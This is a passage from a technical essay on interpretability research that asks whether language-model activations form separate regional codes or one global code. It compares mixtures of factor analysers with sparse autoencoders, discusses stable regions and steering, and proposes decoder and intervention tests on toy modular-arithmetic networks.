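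The main text compares the language models with each other, but it doesn't compare the mixture with a single global dictionary, which would help show whether the space needs several local descriptions. This comparison would be easy to make because the seventh expert, which can use all 32 of its atoms for every text, could serve as the global model. If it described the vectors nearly as well as the mixture, there would be little reason to divide them. If the mixture did clearly better, the cause could simply be that seven dictionaries have seven times as many atoms as one.

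### From changes in dimension to changes in code

Robinson and colleagues (2024) concluded from the stratified token space that a model's behaviour is "necessarily locally, not globally, determined". This doesn't follow, because classes of different dimensions can share a single code, as the gcd classes do in the factored code for the numbers modulo 15.

The same could be true of GPT-2's numbers. Words differ in tense, tone, subject and many other ways that don't apply to "37", so we would expect number tokens to vary in fewer directions even if each direction kept its meaning throughout the vocabulary.

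Neighbour counts can't show whether a code is global or regional, because they depend only on where the points are, not on which token is at which point. The factored and reversed toy codes for the numbers 0 to 7 occupy the same eight places, so a test based on neighbour counts gives the same result for both, although one code is global and the other regional.

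## Whether the hidden layers of language models divide into regions

A token's vector in the embedding table is the same in every text. After the first layer, the vector at the token's position, called an *activation*, also depends on the words before it, so the number of different activations is practically unlimited. Researchers therefore fit a simpler description to a large sample, and their choice of description involves an assumption about the model's internal code.

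### A dictionary or a set of regions

The most common description is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, or dictionary:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_N f_N.

The dictionary can have more than 100,000 entries, but for any one activation nearly all the weights are zero. Each direction f_j is the same vector for every input, as in a global code. The dictionary can still act like a regional code if some entries are active only for inputs of one class.

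Shafran and colleagues instead use a *mixture of factor analysers*, a statistical model from the 1990s. This is the model behind their formula x = μ_k + W_k z + ε, which gives each region k its own centre μ_k and directions W_k. The entries of z, the position along those directions, are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The noise ε is also normal, with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ that all regions share. Each region is therefore a stretched cloud around μ_k with covariance

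C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ.

The clouds overlap, so the model divides each activation among the regions. The share of region k is

R_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j),

where N is the density of the normal distribution and π_k is the fraction of all activations that belong to region k. The best estimate of the position within the region is

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k).

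Training adjusts the centres, directions, noise and fractions to make the sampled activations as probable as possible.

The model also gives two ways to intervene on an activation x. One moves x part of the way towards a centre μ_k, replacing it with (1 − α)x + αμ_k. The other shifts x along a region's directions, replacing it with x + W_k v.

### Two regions in two dimensions

Suppose region 1 has its centre at (0, 0) and the single direction (3, 0), and region 2 has its centre at (8, 0) and the single direction (0, 3). The regions are equally common, and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate. Region 1 has variance 9 + 1 = 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and region 2 has variance 1 horizontally and 10 vertically.

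In this symmetrical case, the shares depend only on how badly a point fits each region. The misfit is the sum, over all coordinates, of the squared distance from the region's centre divided by the variance in that coordinate. A region's share is proportional to e^(−misfit/2).

The point (5, 1) has a misfit of 25/10 + 1/1 = 3.5 for region 1 and 9/1 + 1/10 = 9.1 for region 2. Region 1 gets 94% of the point, although the centre of region 2 is closer. The point's position in region 1 is ẑ = 3 · 5/10 = 1.5, which gives the approximation 1.5 · (3, 0) = (4.5, 0) and leaves (0.5, 1) as noise.

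| Point | Misfit, region 1 | Misfit, region 2 | Share of region 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1), the original | 3.5 | 9.1 | 94% |
| (6.5, 0.5), halfway to the centre of region 2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 25% |
| (2, 1), shifted within region 1 by v = −1 | 1.4 | 36.1 | 100% |
| (20, 20), far from both regions | 440 | 184 | 0% |

The last point fits neither region, but the mixture assigns it to region 2 with near certainty because the shares always add up to 1. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this problem for activations unlike those in the training data. A confident assignment shows only that one region fits better than the others.

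### Broad and narrow regions in Llama and Gemma

The team trained 12 mixtures on activations from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B (layers 8 and 22) and Gemma-2-2B (layers 6 and 18). For each layer, they trained one mixture with about 1,000 regions, one with 8,000 and one with 32,000. Every region had 10 directions, and they trained each mixture on 100 million activations.

Some regions are narrow and contain one token in many contexts, while others cover a broad theme. One narrow region in Llama contains the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. One direction in the region promotes "League" and "Hockey", and another promotes "Committee" and "Congress". A broad region covers films and television, with directions that promote fantasy, sitcoms or detective stories.

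With more regions, most of Gemma's regions became narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000. GPT-5-mini labelled the regions as narrow or broad, and it agreed perfectly with three human annotators on a sample of 29. People agreed with each other much less on whether a direction within a region concerned meaning or form (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

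To compare the mixture with SAEs, the team measured how much of each description its annotators could interpret, weighted by the size of the parts. The average was 96% for mixtures and 29% for SAEs, but the two figures come from different tests. For a position within a region, annotators checked whether the nearest activations shared a concept that the most distant ones lacked. For an SAE direction, a language model checked whether an existing description of that direction fitted the text.

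Reconstruction error is a fairer comparison. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstruct activations better in every setting, but in their own figures the largest mixture has the lower error at two of the four layers. Replacing each activation with the nearest centre gave 1.3 to 1.5 times as much error as the mixtures did, so activations vary around the centres in a structured way. This doesn't show that each region needs its *own* directions, because the team reports no mixture in which all regions share one matrix W. Such a mixture might do nearly as well, because Chang and colleagues found almost parallel slices for different languages in XLM-R.

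### Benchmark scores without regions

The paper's strongest results come from a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that encodes a given variable. Changing that part should change the model's answer accordingly. In RAVEL, the variable is the continent, country or language of a named entity. In MCQA, it is a pointer to the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

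The table gives accuracy in percent. PCA uses one global set of directions, those in which the activations vary most. DBM, the masking method, uses labelled examples to choose which coordinates to change. DAS, the strongest method, uses labelled examples to learn the directions themselves.

| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
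| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | MCQA pointer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama | MCQA pointer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

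The mixture beats the SAEs in all eight rows, DBM in five, and DAS in two rows, each time by less than two points. It isn't entirely unsupervised here, because the team used the masking method to select its relevant parts. The team also trained new, smaller mixtures on the benchmark's own data instead of using the large ones described above. These had 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA.

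All five of the mixture's wins over DBM are on RAVEL. In an appendix, Shafran and colleagues report a control that uses one factor analyser, with one centre and one set of directions, for the whole space. It matched the mixture's score on RAVEL, so the improvement over DBM can't be evidence for dividing the space.

On MCQA, the same single-analyser control reached only about 35% in both models, far below the mixture. The team takes this as support for local descriptions in more complex tasks. But the single analyser had at most 50 directions, while even the smallest mixture had 100 regions with 25 directions each. The single analyser may have failed because its few directions didn't include the pointer. PCA, which also uses a single global set of directions, scored 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama, beating the mixture on Llama, so MCQA doesn't require regions either.

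A further control used only the centres of the regions and left out the directions inside them. On Gemma, this barely changed the RAVEL scores but lowered the MCQA score from 80% to 39%. One can therefore read an entity's continent either from the region an activation belongs to or from its position along a few global directions.

### Why one smooth curve also produces regions

A mixture with 8,000 regions returns 8,000 regions whatever the shape of the data. Suppose the data lie evenly around a circle, as the numbers modulo 113 do at one frequency in the addition network, and each region has a single direction. If the regions divide the circle into equal arcs, each region's centre is near the middle of its arc, and its direction follows the tangent there. The table shows how much of the variance the regions fail to describe.

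| Number of regions | Variance left over |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.05% |

The circle has no gaps, and the network uses the same cosine and sine for every number, so one region with two directions would describe the data exactly. A mixture of eight regions also fits nearly perfectly, with the directions of neighbouring regions 45° apart. Someone who saw only this mixture might wrongly conclude that the network has eight codes.

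The fit also keeps improving as regions are added, so it gives no natural stopping point for counting them. Several separate pieces would produce the same kind of improvement if each were curved.

Shafran and colleagues describe their regions as tiles that together cover curved surfaces, and don't claim that the regions are separate. Some of their results fit this description. When they compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. For example, happiness and surprise have their own regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. The researchers don't report how often randomly chosen regions share a theme, so it is hard to say how strong this pattern is.

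Li and Sarwate take their mixture of dictionaries as evidence against a smooth global surface, though they say they haven't worked out the mathematics. But their mixture would also divide a single curved surface into regions, so the division alone doesn't show that the pieces are separate. Testing for that would mean looking for gaps between the regions or places where they meet irregularly, as Robinson and colleagues did for the embedding table.

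### Steering towards a centre

Steering goes beyond fit by testing whether the later layers respond to the parts that a description identifies. For each layer, the team chose 250 regions at random, started from the prompt "I think that", and moved the last activation towards each region's centre. They did the same with 250 SAE directions, adding each one to the activation instead. GPT-4o-mini rated the completions from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the intended concept. The final score combined the two ratings at the best steering strength for each region or direction.

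On Gemma, the mixtures' median score was about twice that of the SAEs. On Llama it was about a third higher, with weaker results at layer 8. The gains came from the concept ratings, while fluency was slightly lower on average. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method.

The way an activation is moved matters as much as the choice of target. In a preliminary test on Gemma, moving the activation towards a centre scored 0.24 on average, while adding the centre to it scored 0.12. For SAE directions, adding scored slightly higher than moving towards them (0.20 compared with 0.18). All four averages are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

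These results show that the centres are useful targets for steering and that later layers respond to them in a meaningful way. A global code would also allow this, without the region having a code of its own. The centre of the film region is an average of activations from texts about films. In a factored code, this average would contain the direction for "film", so moving an activation towards it would strengthen that direction and weaken whatever the activation contained before.

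Shifts along a region's directions are more relevant, because a regional code predicts that these directions lose or change their meaning outside the region. Shafran and colleagues note in an appendix that such shifts often promote the expected subtopic even when the activation starts outside the region. In Llama's region for US cities, for example, one direction promotes "Brooklyn" and "Manhattan", and another promotes "suburbs". The observation suggests that at least some directions keep their meaning elsewhere, as in a global code. But they present it as a qualitative observation with selected examples, and don't measure how often a direction's effect changes with the starting region.

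### Stable regions

An older line of work defines regions by how later layers respond to activations, rather than by where the activations lie. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) predicted that small disturbances to the activations a model really produces should barely change its output, so that the output forms a "plateau" around each real activation. They reasoned that if a model stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere slightly with each other, and later layers have to correct the errors.

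Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this by moving gradually from one activation to another. They took the activations A and B at the last token of two prompts, after the first layer. They then replaced A with a mixture of the two and measured how far the final activation moved:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

F stands for the remaining layers, and α runs from 0 to 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first as α increased, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For a "cloud of mist" and a "cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly throughout.

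The team repeated the test on models of up to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models showed almost none. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but many of them could simply correspond to different tokens. In their examples, the pairs of texts with the most even changes always ended in the same token, even when the texts had little else in common, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. This would make sense after a single layer, when an activation may still mostly reflect the current token.

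Stable regions are also compatible with a global code. In the factored toy code for the numbers 0 to 7, an odd number differs from the even number of the same size by the vector u. Let t be the distance along u, and suppose a later layer computes

ReLU(10t − 4.5) − ReLU(10t − 5.5).

As one moves from 6 to 7, the output stays at 0 until t = 0.45, then jumps, and stays at 1 from t = 0.55 onwards. The direction v still represents size on both sides of the jump. A sharp boundary therefore shows that the network makes a decision there, but every direction can keep the same meaning across it.

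Later work supports the idea that specific directions matter across many activations. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, and recorded the angle at which the output left its plateau. They compared pure directions for concepts such as gender or wealth with mixtures of two such directions. A fitted exponent p would be 2 if only the overall size of a disturbance mattered, and higher if the model were especially sensitive to the pure directions.

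The median exponent was 2.30 for concept directions, 2.19 for SAE directions and 2.02 for random ones. An exponent of 2.30 is a small effect, since it means that an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction before the plateau ends. The 2.30 figure is a median over 30 unrelated starting points, which suggests that the same directions matter in different places. However, the test measures only how much the output changes, so a direction could still have a different meaning at each starting point. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that the plateaus could arise because the model pulls disturbed activations back to a lower-dimensional surface. This would resemble the finding in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) that activations displaced in the middle layers tended to return towards their usual course.

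Dictionary descriptions seem to miss something about the plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* reports that artificial activations built from SAE directions lacked the plateaus found around real ones. Real activations may lie in regions that a sum of directions doesn't capture, or the artificial sums may have combined the right directions in the wrong proportions.

### The much smaller linear pieces

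A ReLU network also divides its input space in a simpler sense, into *linear pieces*. Within each piece, the same neurons stay above zero and the network computes one fixed linear function of its input. At each boundary, a neuron's sum crosses zero, which switches the neuron on or off and changes the linear function. In the toy formula above, the path from 6 to 7 crosses two such boundaries, at t = 0.45 and t = 0.55, but has only one jump.

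In real models, the difference between the number of gate switches and the number of jumps in the output is far greater. Janiak and colleagues counted the neurons in Qwen2-0.5B's last layer whose gates had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. They typically found hundreds or thousands, while the output jumped only once. The count is a minimum because it leaves out the other layers and any gate that switched and then switched back. The gates in this model are smooth, so its pieces are only approximately linear.

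These linear pieces exist in every ReLU network, including the addition network with its global circles, so they aren't evidence for regional codes, but they help explain where the jumps come from. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large become flatter with each layer. When they held the output of the MLPs constant along the path, the plateaus disappeared, whereas doing the same to the attention heads had little effect. More neurons switched per unit of distance near a jump than elsewhere. A stable region seems to contain many linear pieces with similar functions, and the boundaries between pieces seem to be closer together at the region's edge.

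Linear pieces can also become larger for reasons unrelated to classes of input. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) placed a small frame of points around an input and counted the neurons that were on at some of the points and off at others. This count fell late in training, so the boundaries between linear pieces had moved away from the data.

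They attribute this to *massive activations*, a handful of entries in a vector that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one entry is 1,000 and a neuron's weight for it is 0.1, it adds 100 to the neuron's sum, so small changes in the other entries are unlikely to switch the neuron off. In the language model Pythia 160M, setting the six largest entries to zero raised the count from about 2,480 to 3,260, while zeroing six random entries barely changed it. The large entries usually have the same positions and similar values for every input, so they can keep an activation far from any boundary without indicating its class.

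## How to test whether regions have separate codes

For the numbers modulo 15, one can write down all fifteen vectors under each hypothesis and calculate how a test would turn out, as the table does for three codes. This isn't possible for a language model, because nobody can work out beforehand what its activations should look like if its regions have separate codes. The table uses the directions of the factored code for 15: s for the sign modulo 3, g and h for the circle of remainders modulo 5, and z₃ and z₅ for multiples of 3 and 5. g′, h′, s′ and z₀ are extra directions at right angles to all of these.

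| Numbers | Factored | Shared subspace, used differently | Separate subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ | ±s plus g, h, −g or −h | the same | the same |
| J₃: 6, 12, 9, 3 | z₃ plus g, h, −g, −h | z₃ plus g, −h, −g, h | z₃ plus g′, h′, −g′, −h′ |
| J₅: 10, 5 | z₅ plus s, −s | z₅ plus s, −s | z₅ plus s′, −s′ |
| 0 | z₃ + z₅ | z₃ + z₅ | z₀ |

Both codes represent the units in the same way. The shared code places J₃ on the same circle as the units, but in reverse order. The separate code gives each class its own directions.

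### Matching the structure of a class

Chen and colleagues matched their random sets to the gcd classes only in size. The 40 members of J₃ also have the same remainder modulo 3, while a random set of 40 numbers contains all three remainders. Testing whether being a *class* matters requires other sets whose members share a remainder modulo 3, and these can be drawn from the units.

| Class | Size | Matched sets of units | Number of such sets |
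|---|---|---|---|
| J₃ | 40 | same remainder modulo 3 | 2 |
| J₅ | 20 | same remainder modulo 5 | 4 |
| J₁₅ | 10 | same remainders modulo 3 and 5 | 8 |
| J₁₁ | 8 | same remainder modulo 11 | 10 |

If the code for 165 is factored and uses 1, 3 and 4 dimensions for the waves of the primes 3, 5 and 11, as the published counts suggest, then J₃ varies in 7 dimensions. The units with remainder 1 modulo 3 also vary in 7, so J₃ is not compressed relative to them. It would look compressed if compared only with a random set of 40 numbers, which can vary in as many as 11. If J₃ needed clearly fewer dimensions than both of these matched sets, the network would be treating the class in a special way.

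Pooling J₃ with one of its matched sets gives a sharper prediction. If the code is factored, the pooled set has 8 dimensions, because both sets vary in the same 7 and the difference between their centres adds one more. The total is also 8 if the classes share a subspace but use it differently. If the subspaces are separate, the total is 7 + 7 + 1 = 15.

### Strong waves and readable remainders

A strong wave in a Fourier transform does not guarantee that a simple decoder can read the remainder it seems to encode. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, prove this with a code that places each number n on a line at

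e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋.

The first term depends on the remainder modulo T, and the second counts how many whole Ts fit into n. The table shows the numbers 0 to 7 with T = 2 and A = 1, for two values of B.

| B | Even numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 | Odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 | Most a single threshold can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5 of 8 |

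In both rows, the odd numbers are on average 1 higher than the even ones. The strength of the wave with period 2 depends only on this difference, so it is the same in both rows. But in the second row, the numbers of each parity are so spread out that odd and even alternate along the line, and no threshold can separate them. With longer lists, the best accuracy falls towards 50%, while the wave can be arbitrarily strong.

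The same thing happens in trained models. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM's number embeddings had the stronger wave at period 10. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 0.85 on the transformer and no better than chance on the LSTM. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks in its spectrum.

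The theorem also includes a converse, that no linear probe can beat chance if there is no wave at period T. The proof shows only that the remainder classes have the same average, which isn't quite enough. For example, four even numbers could all sit at 0 and four odd numbers at −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both averages are 0, so there is no wave, but a threshold at 0.5 still classifies 7 of the 8 numbers correctly.

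We cannot tell from the key frequencies that Chen and colleagues found in each class whether the network's later layers could read a remainder from the embedding with one fixed matrix, but a decoder tests this directly.

### Training a decoder on one class and testing it on another

For modulus 165, one can train a linear decoder to predict the remainder modulo 11 from the embeddings of the 80 units, then apply it unchanged to the multiples of 3 and of 5. In the small codes for 15, the corresponding decoder predicts the remainder modulo 5. It outputs 1, 2, 4 or 3 when the vector lies furthest along g, h, −g or −h, respectively.

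On J₃, this decoder gets all four numbers right if the code is factored. If J₃ runs backwards around the circle, the decoder gets 6 and 9 right but assigns remainder 3 to the number 12 and remainder 2 to the number 3. If J₃ has its own plane, its vectors have no component along g or h, and the decoder can do no better than chance.

The next table gives the expected number of correct answers for modulus 165. For the shared subspace, it assumes that the waves for 11 are reversed in every class except the units.

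| Tested on | Factored | Shared, reversed | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₃ (40 numbers) | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| J₅ (20 numbers) | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| J₁₅ (10 numbers) | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The decoder's mistakes are as informative as its accuracy. With reversed waves, it returns the inverse of the true remainder modulo 11, such as 6 instead of 2, so it is right only for 1 and 10, which are their own inverses. With separate subspaces, it gives the same answer for every number, which is right for one remainder in ten.

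Three precautions matter in practice:

- **Reduce the embeddings to a dozen or so dimensions first.** An embedding has 128 coordinates and there are only 80 units, so a decoder that uses all of them could fit any labels, including random ones.
- **Subtract each class's average before testing.** The marker for multiples of 3 never appears among the units, so training leaves the decoder's weight on it undetermined. That weight could spoil the answers for J₃ even in a perfectly factored code.
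- **Include a matched transfer within the units.** One can train on units with remainder 1 modulo 3 and test both on units with remainder 2 and on J₃. If the decoder fails equally on both, the border between gcd classes is not the cause.

Fitting a separate decoder to each class proves little when the classes are small. The ten vectors of J₁₅ span at most nine dimensions around their centre. If they span all nine, a linear decoder can assign the ten remainders to them in any order.

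### Comparing the centres of the classes

A factored code also restricts where the classes lie relative to each other. Suppose the embedding of every number x is a sum

p₃(x) + p₅(x) + p₁₁(x),

in which each part depends only on the remainder modulo that prime. Let z₃ be the part for remainder 0 modulo 3 and m₃ the average of the parts for remainders 1 and 2, and define z₅, m₅ and m₁₁ in the same way. Each class contains every combination of its non-zero remainders equally often, so the averages are

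centre(J₁) = m₃ + m₅ + m₁₁

centre(J₃) = z₃ + m₅ + m₁₁

centre(J₅) = m₃ + z₅ + m₁₁

centre(J₁₅) = z₃ + z₅ + m₁₁.

Subtracting gives

centre(J₁₅) − centre(J₅) = z₃ − m₃ = centre(J₃) − centre(J₁).

The step from "not a multiple of 3" to "multiple of 3" must therefore be the same vector whether or not the number is a multiple of 5. By the same argument, the same step leads from J₁₁ to J₃₃ and from J₅₅ to 0. Four vectors (a starting point, plus one step for each prime) determine all eight centres. The derivation doesn't assume that the parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a failed test would count against any code that sums one part per prime.

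In the separate code for 15, the two differences are z₀ − z₅ and z₃, which are at right angles. Real results will fall between equal and perpendicular, so it helps to compare them with chance. The embedding for 165 varies in only about ten dimensions, where the cosine between two unrelated vectors typically has a magnitude of around 0.3, so a cosine of 0.5 would not be far above chance.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The reversed code also passes, because turning J₃ around its circle doesn't move its centre. A network might also mark its classes with three neat steps but use an unrelated code inside each class.

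To include the vectors inside the classes, one can fit the best sum of three parts to all 165 embeddings and measure how much of the variance it explains. With two parts, the same fit explains 100% of the variance in the factored code for 15, 81% in the reversed code and 63% in the separate one. A figure of around 80% is therefore not enough to show that a code is factored, because a code with an entire class reversed can produce it. One also needs to break down the unexplained variance by class and by direction.

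### Swapping parts and changing the class signal

Decoders and centres describe what a network stores, not what it does with it. Interchange interventions, which Zheng and colleagues used on small algebras, can test the latter. For a vector x and a vector y from another question, the vector with one part swapped is

x̂ = x + P(y − x),

where P keeps only the directions of the part in question.

The correct answer to 7 · 2 modulo 15 is 14, and the embedding of 7 is s + h. One experiment replaces the component of this embedding in the plane of g and h with the corresponding component for 3, a number from another class. A second experiment keeps the original component and changes the class signal by replacing s with z₃.

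| Change to the embedding of 7 | Factored | Shared, reversed | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part modulo 5 taken from 3 | becomes 13, answer 11 | remains 7, answer 14 | remainder modulo 5 lost |
| s replaced by z₃ | becomes 12, answer 9 | becomes 3, answer 6 | a multiple of 3, otherwise arbitrary |

In the second row, the component h stays the same throughout, but in the reversed code its meaning changes along with the class signal.

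A successful swap in the embedding confirms only that the embedding is factored. In the factored column, the altered vector is exactly the embedding of another number, 13 or 12, so a network that answers every question correctly must give the right product for it, however its later layers work. Learning about the computation requires making the swap further along, at the equals sign.

After the MLP, the vector at the equals sign encodes the product. One can replace the modulo 5 part of the final vector for 7 · 2 = 14 with the modulo 5 part of the final vector for 4 · 3 = 12. If the output code is factored, the model should answer 2, which has the same remainder as 14 modulo 3 and the same remainder as 12 modulo 5.

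The most useful experiment between attention and the MLP changes only the class signal. The local identity of J₃ modulo 165 is 111. Multiplying a unit a by 111 changes its remainder modulo 3 to 0 and leaves its remainders modulo 5 and 11 unchanged, so the questions a · b and 111a · b differ only in the first number's remainder modulo 3. Averaging the difference between their vectors at the equals sign over half of the questions estimates the class signal. Averaging separately for units with remainders 1 and 2 modulo 3 is best, because otherwise the vector still contains the sign (whether the remainder was 1 or 2) after the change.

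One then adds this difference to the vectors of the other half. If the computation is factored, the answer to 7 · 2 should change from 14 to 69, which is a multiple of 3 and has the same remainders as 14 modulo 5 and 11. If the MLP applies a different computation to each class, the remainders modulo 5 and 11 should change too. This experiment comes closest to testing the routing that Chen and colleagues propose, and it works even if the embedding is perfectly factored.

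### Removing the directions of one class

Another intervention is to remove the directions in which one class varies and measure the damage to every class. The simplest version changes only the first number and uses a unit as the second, because the product then belongs to the same class as the first number.

| Directions removed | Damaged classes, factored or shared | Damaged class, separate |
|---|---|---|
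| those of J₁₅ | J₁, J₃, J₅, J₁₅ | J₁₅ |
| those of J₃₃ | J₁, J₃, J₁₁, J₃₃ | J₃₃ |
| those of J₅₅ | J₁, J₅, J₁₁, J₅₅ | J₅₅ |

J₁₅ varies only with the remainder modulo 11, so in a factored code the model uses its directions for every number that isn't a multiple of 11. Removing them should reduce accuracy to about 10% in four classes. The wrong answers should still have the right remainders modulo 3 and 5, which would distinguish the loss of one part of the code from general disruption.

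The experiment can't distinguish a factored code from a shared subspace that the classes use differently, because it removes the same directions in both cases. Removing the same number of random directions is an imperfect baseline, because most random directions in a 128-dimensional space barely overlap with the ten that matter. A better baseline is to remove the directions of one prime and compare the damage with that of another.

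### Vectors the network never produces

An intervention is informative only if the network handles the altered vector as it would a natural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common methods often produce vectors outside the natural range. In the code for 15, the remainders 1 and 2 modulo 5 sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the circle. Combining the first coordinate of remainder 1 with the second coordinate of remainder 2 gives (1, 1), which is 1.4 times as far from the centre as any real remainder. A swap should therefore replace whole circles rather than single coordinates, and for the prime 11 it should replace all the circles together. Removing a circle is riskier than swapping it, because removal moves every number to the circle's centre, where no non-zero remainder lies.

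Grant and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a network of three ReLU neurons that outputs class A if any of them is active. The third neuron is silent for every natural input of either class. The researchers then take an input of class B and add the average difference between the classes, the usual way to steer the network towards A. The output changes to A, but for one of the two class B inputs this happens only because the third neuron fires. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that they had found the direction the network uses for A.

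A departure does no harm if it only moves along a direction that later layers ignore, because it can't change the result. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made, and that a change may look harmless in one context but alter the output in another. Nobody can try every context in a language model, but in the multiplication network one can repeat each swap with all 165 values of the second number.

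In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that an intervention's distance from the nearest natural activation hardly helped to show whether its success should be distrusted. They planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the prompts in the test set, so the researchers could switch them off after an intervention and see whether its success had depended on them. In a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", successful interventions that depended on a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did.

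Liu and Chen got better results by checking the later neurons. They forced each neuron back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This detected most of the false successes in which some neuron left its usual range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task when the researchers barred their search from using the main directions.

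This check would be easy to run on the multiplication network, because one can give it every possible input and record every value each neuron takes. One can also record which sets of neurons are active together, which would help with the unusual combinations.

### Causal models that hold for part of the inputs

The tests so far concern single parts of a code, while *causal abstraction* tests a complete account of a computation. A researcher writes the account as a causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables, and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The researcher then replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, and makes the same swap in the corresponding part of the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the program predicts. Using this approach, *Causal Abstractions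 of Neural Networks* (2021) found that a BERT-based model partially followed a proposed structure for logical inference.

If only 70% of swaps work, the account may be roughly right for all inputs, or exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) allow for the second possibility by dividing the inputs into groups and giving each group its own causal model. Inputs that no other model fits are assigned to a trivial model, which leaves the intermediate steps unspecified. The share of inputs assigned to the non-trivial models measures the *strength* of the account, and the interchange accuracy measures its *faithfulness*.

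The main example is GPT-2 small, trained further to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10. One candidate model of its method computes X + Y first, another computes Y + Z first, and others keep one of the numbers separate. In the middle layers, none of these models fitted all the inputs, and combinations of them covered more inputs at high levels of faithfulness than single models did. The difference was clearer in a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

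These results fit the idea that a network computes differently for different inputs, but the method weakens the evidence in two ways. The algorithm builds each group by looking for inputs on which a model's swaps succeed, and the same swaps then determine the score, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. The groups are also lists of inputs, with no rule for assigning new ones. The gcd classes avoid both problems because arithmetic defines them in advance.

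Pîslar and colleagues learned the directions for each variable from all the inputs and kept them when they combined the models. The groups differ only in which variable the network is supposed to use. A successful combination is therefore evidence of routing, but not evidence that a direction changes its meaning between groups.

Applied to modulus 165, a factored account would be one causal model with a variable for each remainder, and a regional account would combine eight models, one for each class. In a combined model, the variables of all the other classes are empty for a given input. The regional account therefore makes no prediction for a swap between numbers from different classes, which make up 69% of all pairs, while the factored account predicts the answer every time. Within a class the two accounts can agree completely. **A fair comparison between them thus depends on swaps between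 classes, which a researcher who studies one class at a time will never make.**

### Why the mapping needs limits

The result also depends on how freely a researcher can choose which part of the network represents a variable. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the usual method, rotates the activations and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable. It adjusts the rotation until swapping a variable's coordinates between inputs has the predicted effect. This assumes that each variable lies in a fixed subspace, as in a global code.

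Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, when the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. An unrestricted mapping can then identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer, so we learn nothing about the network from the match.

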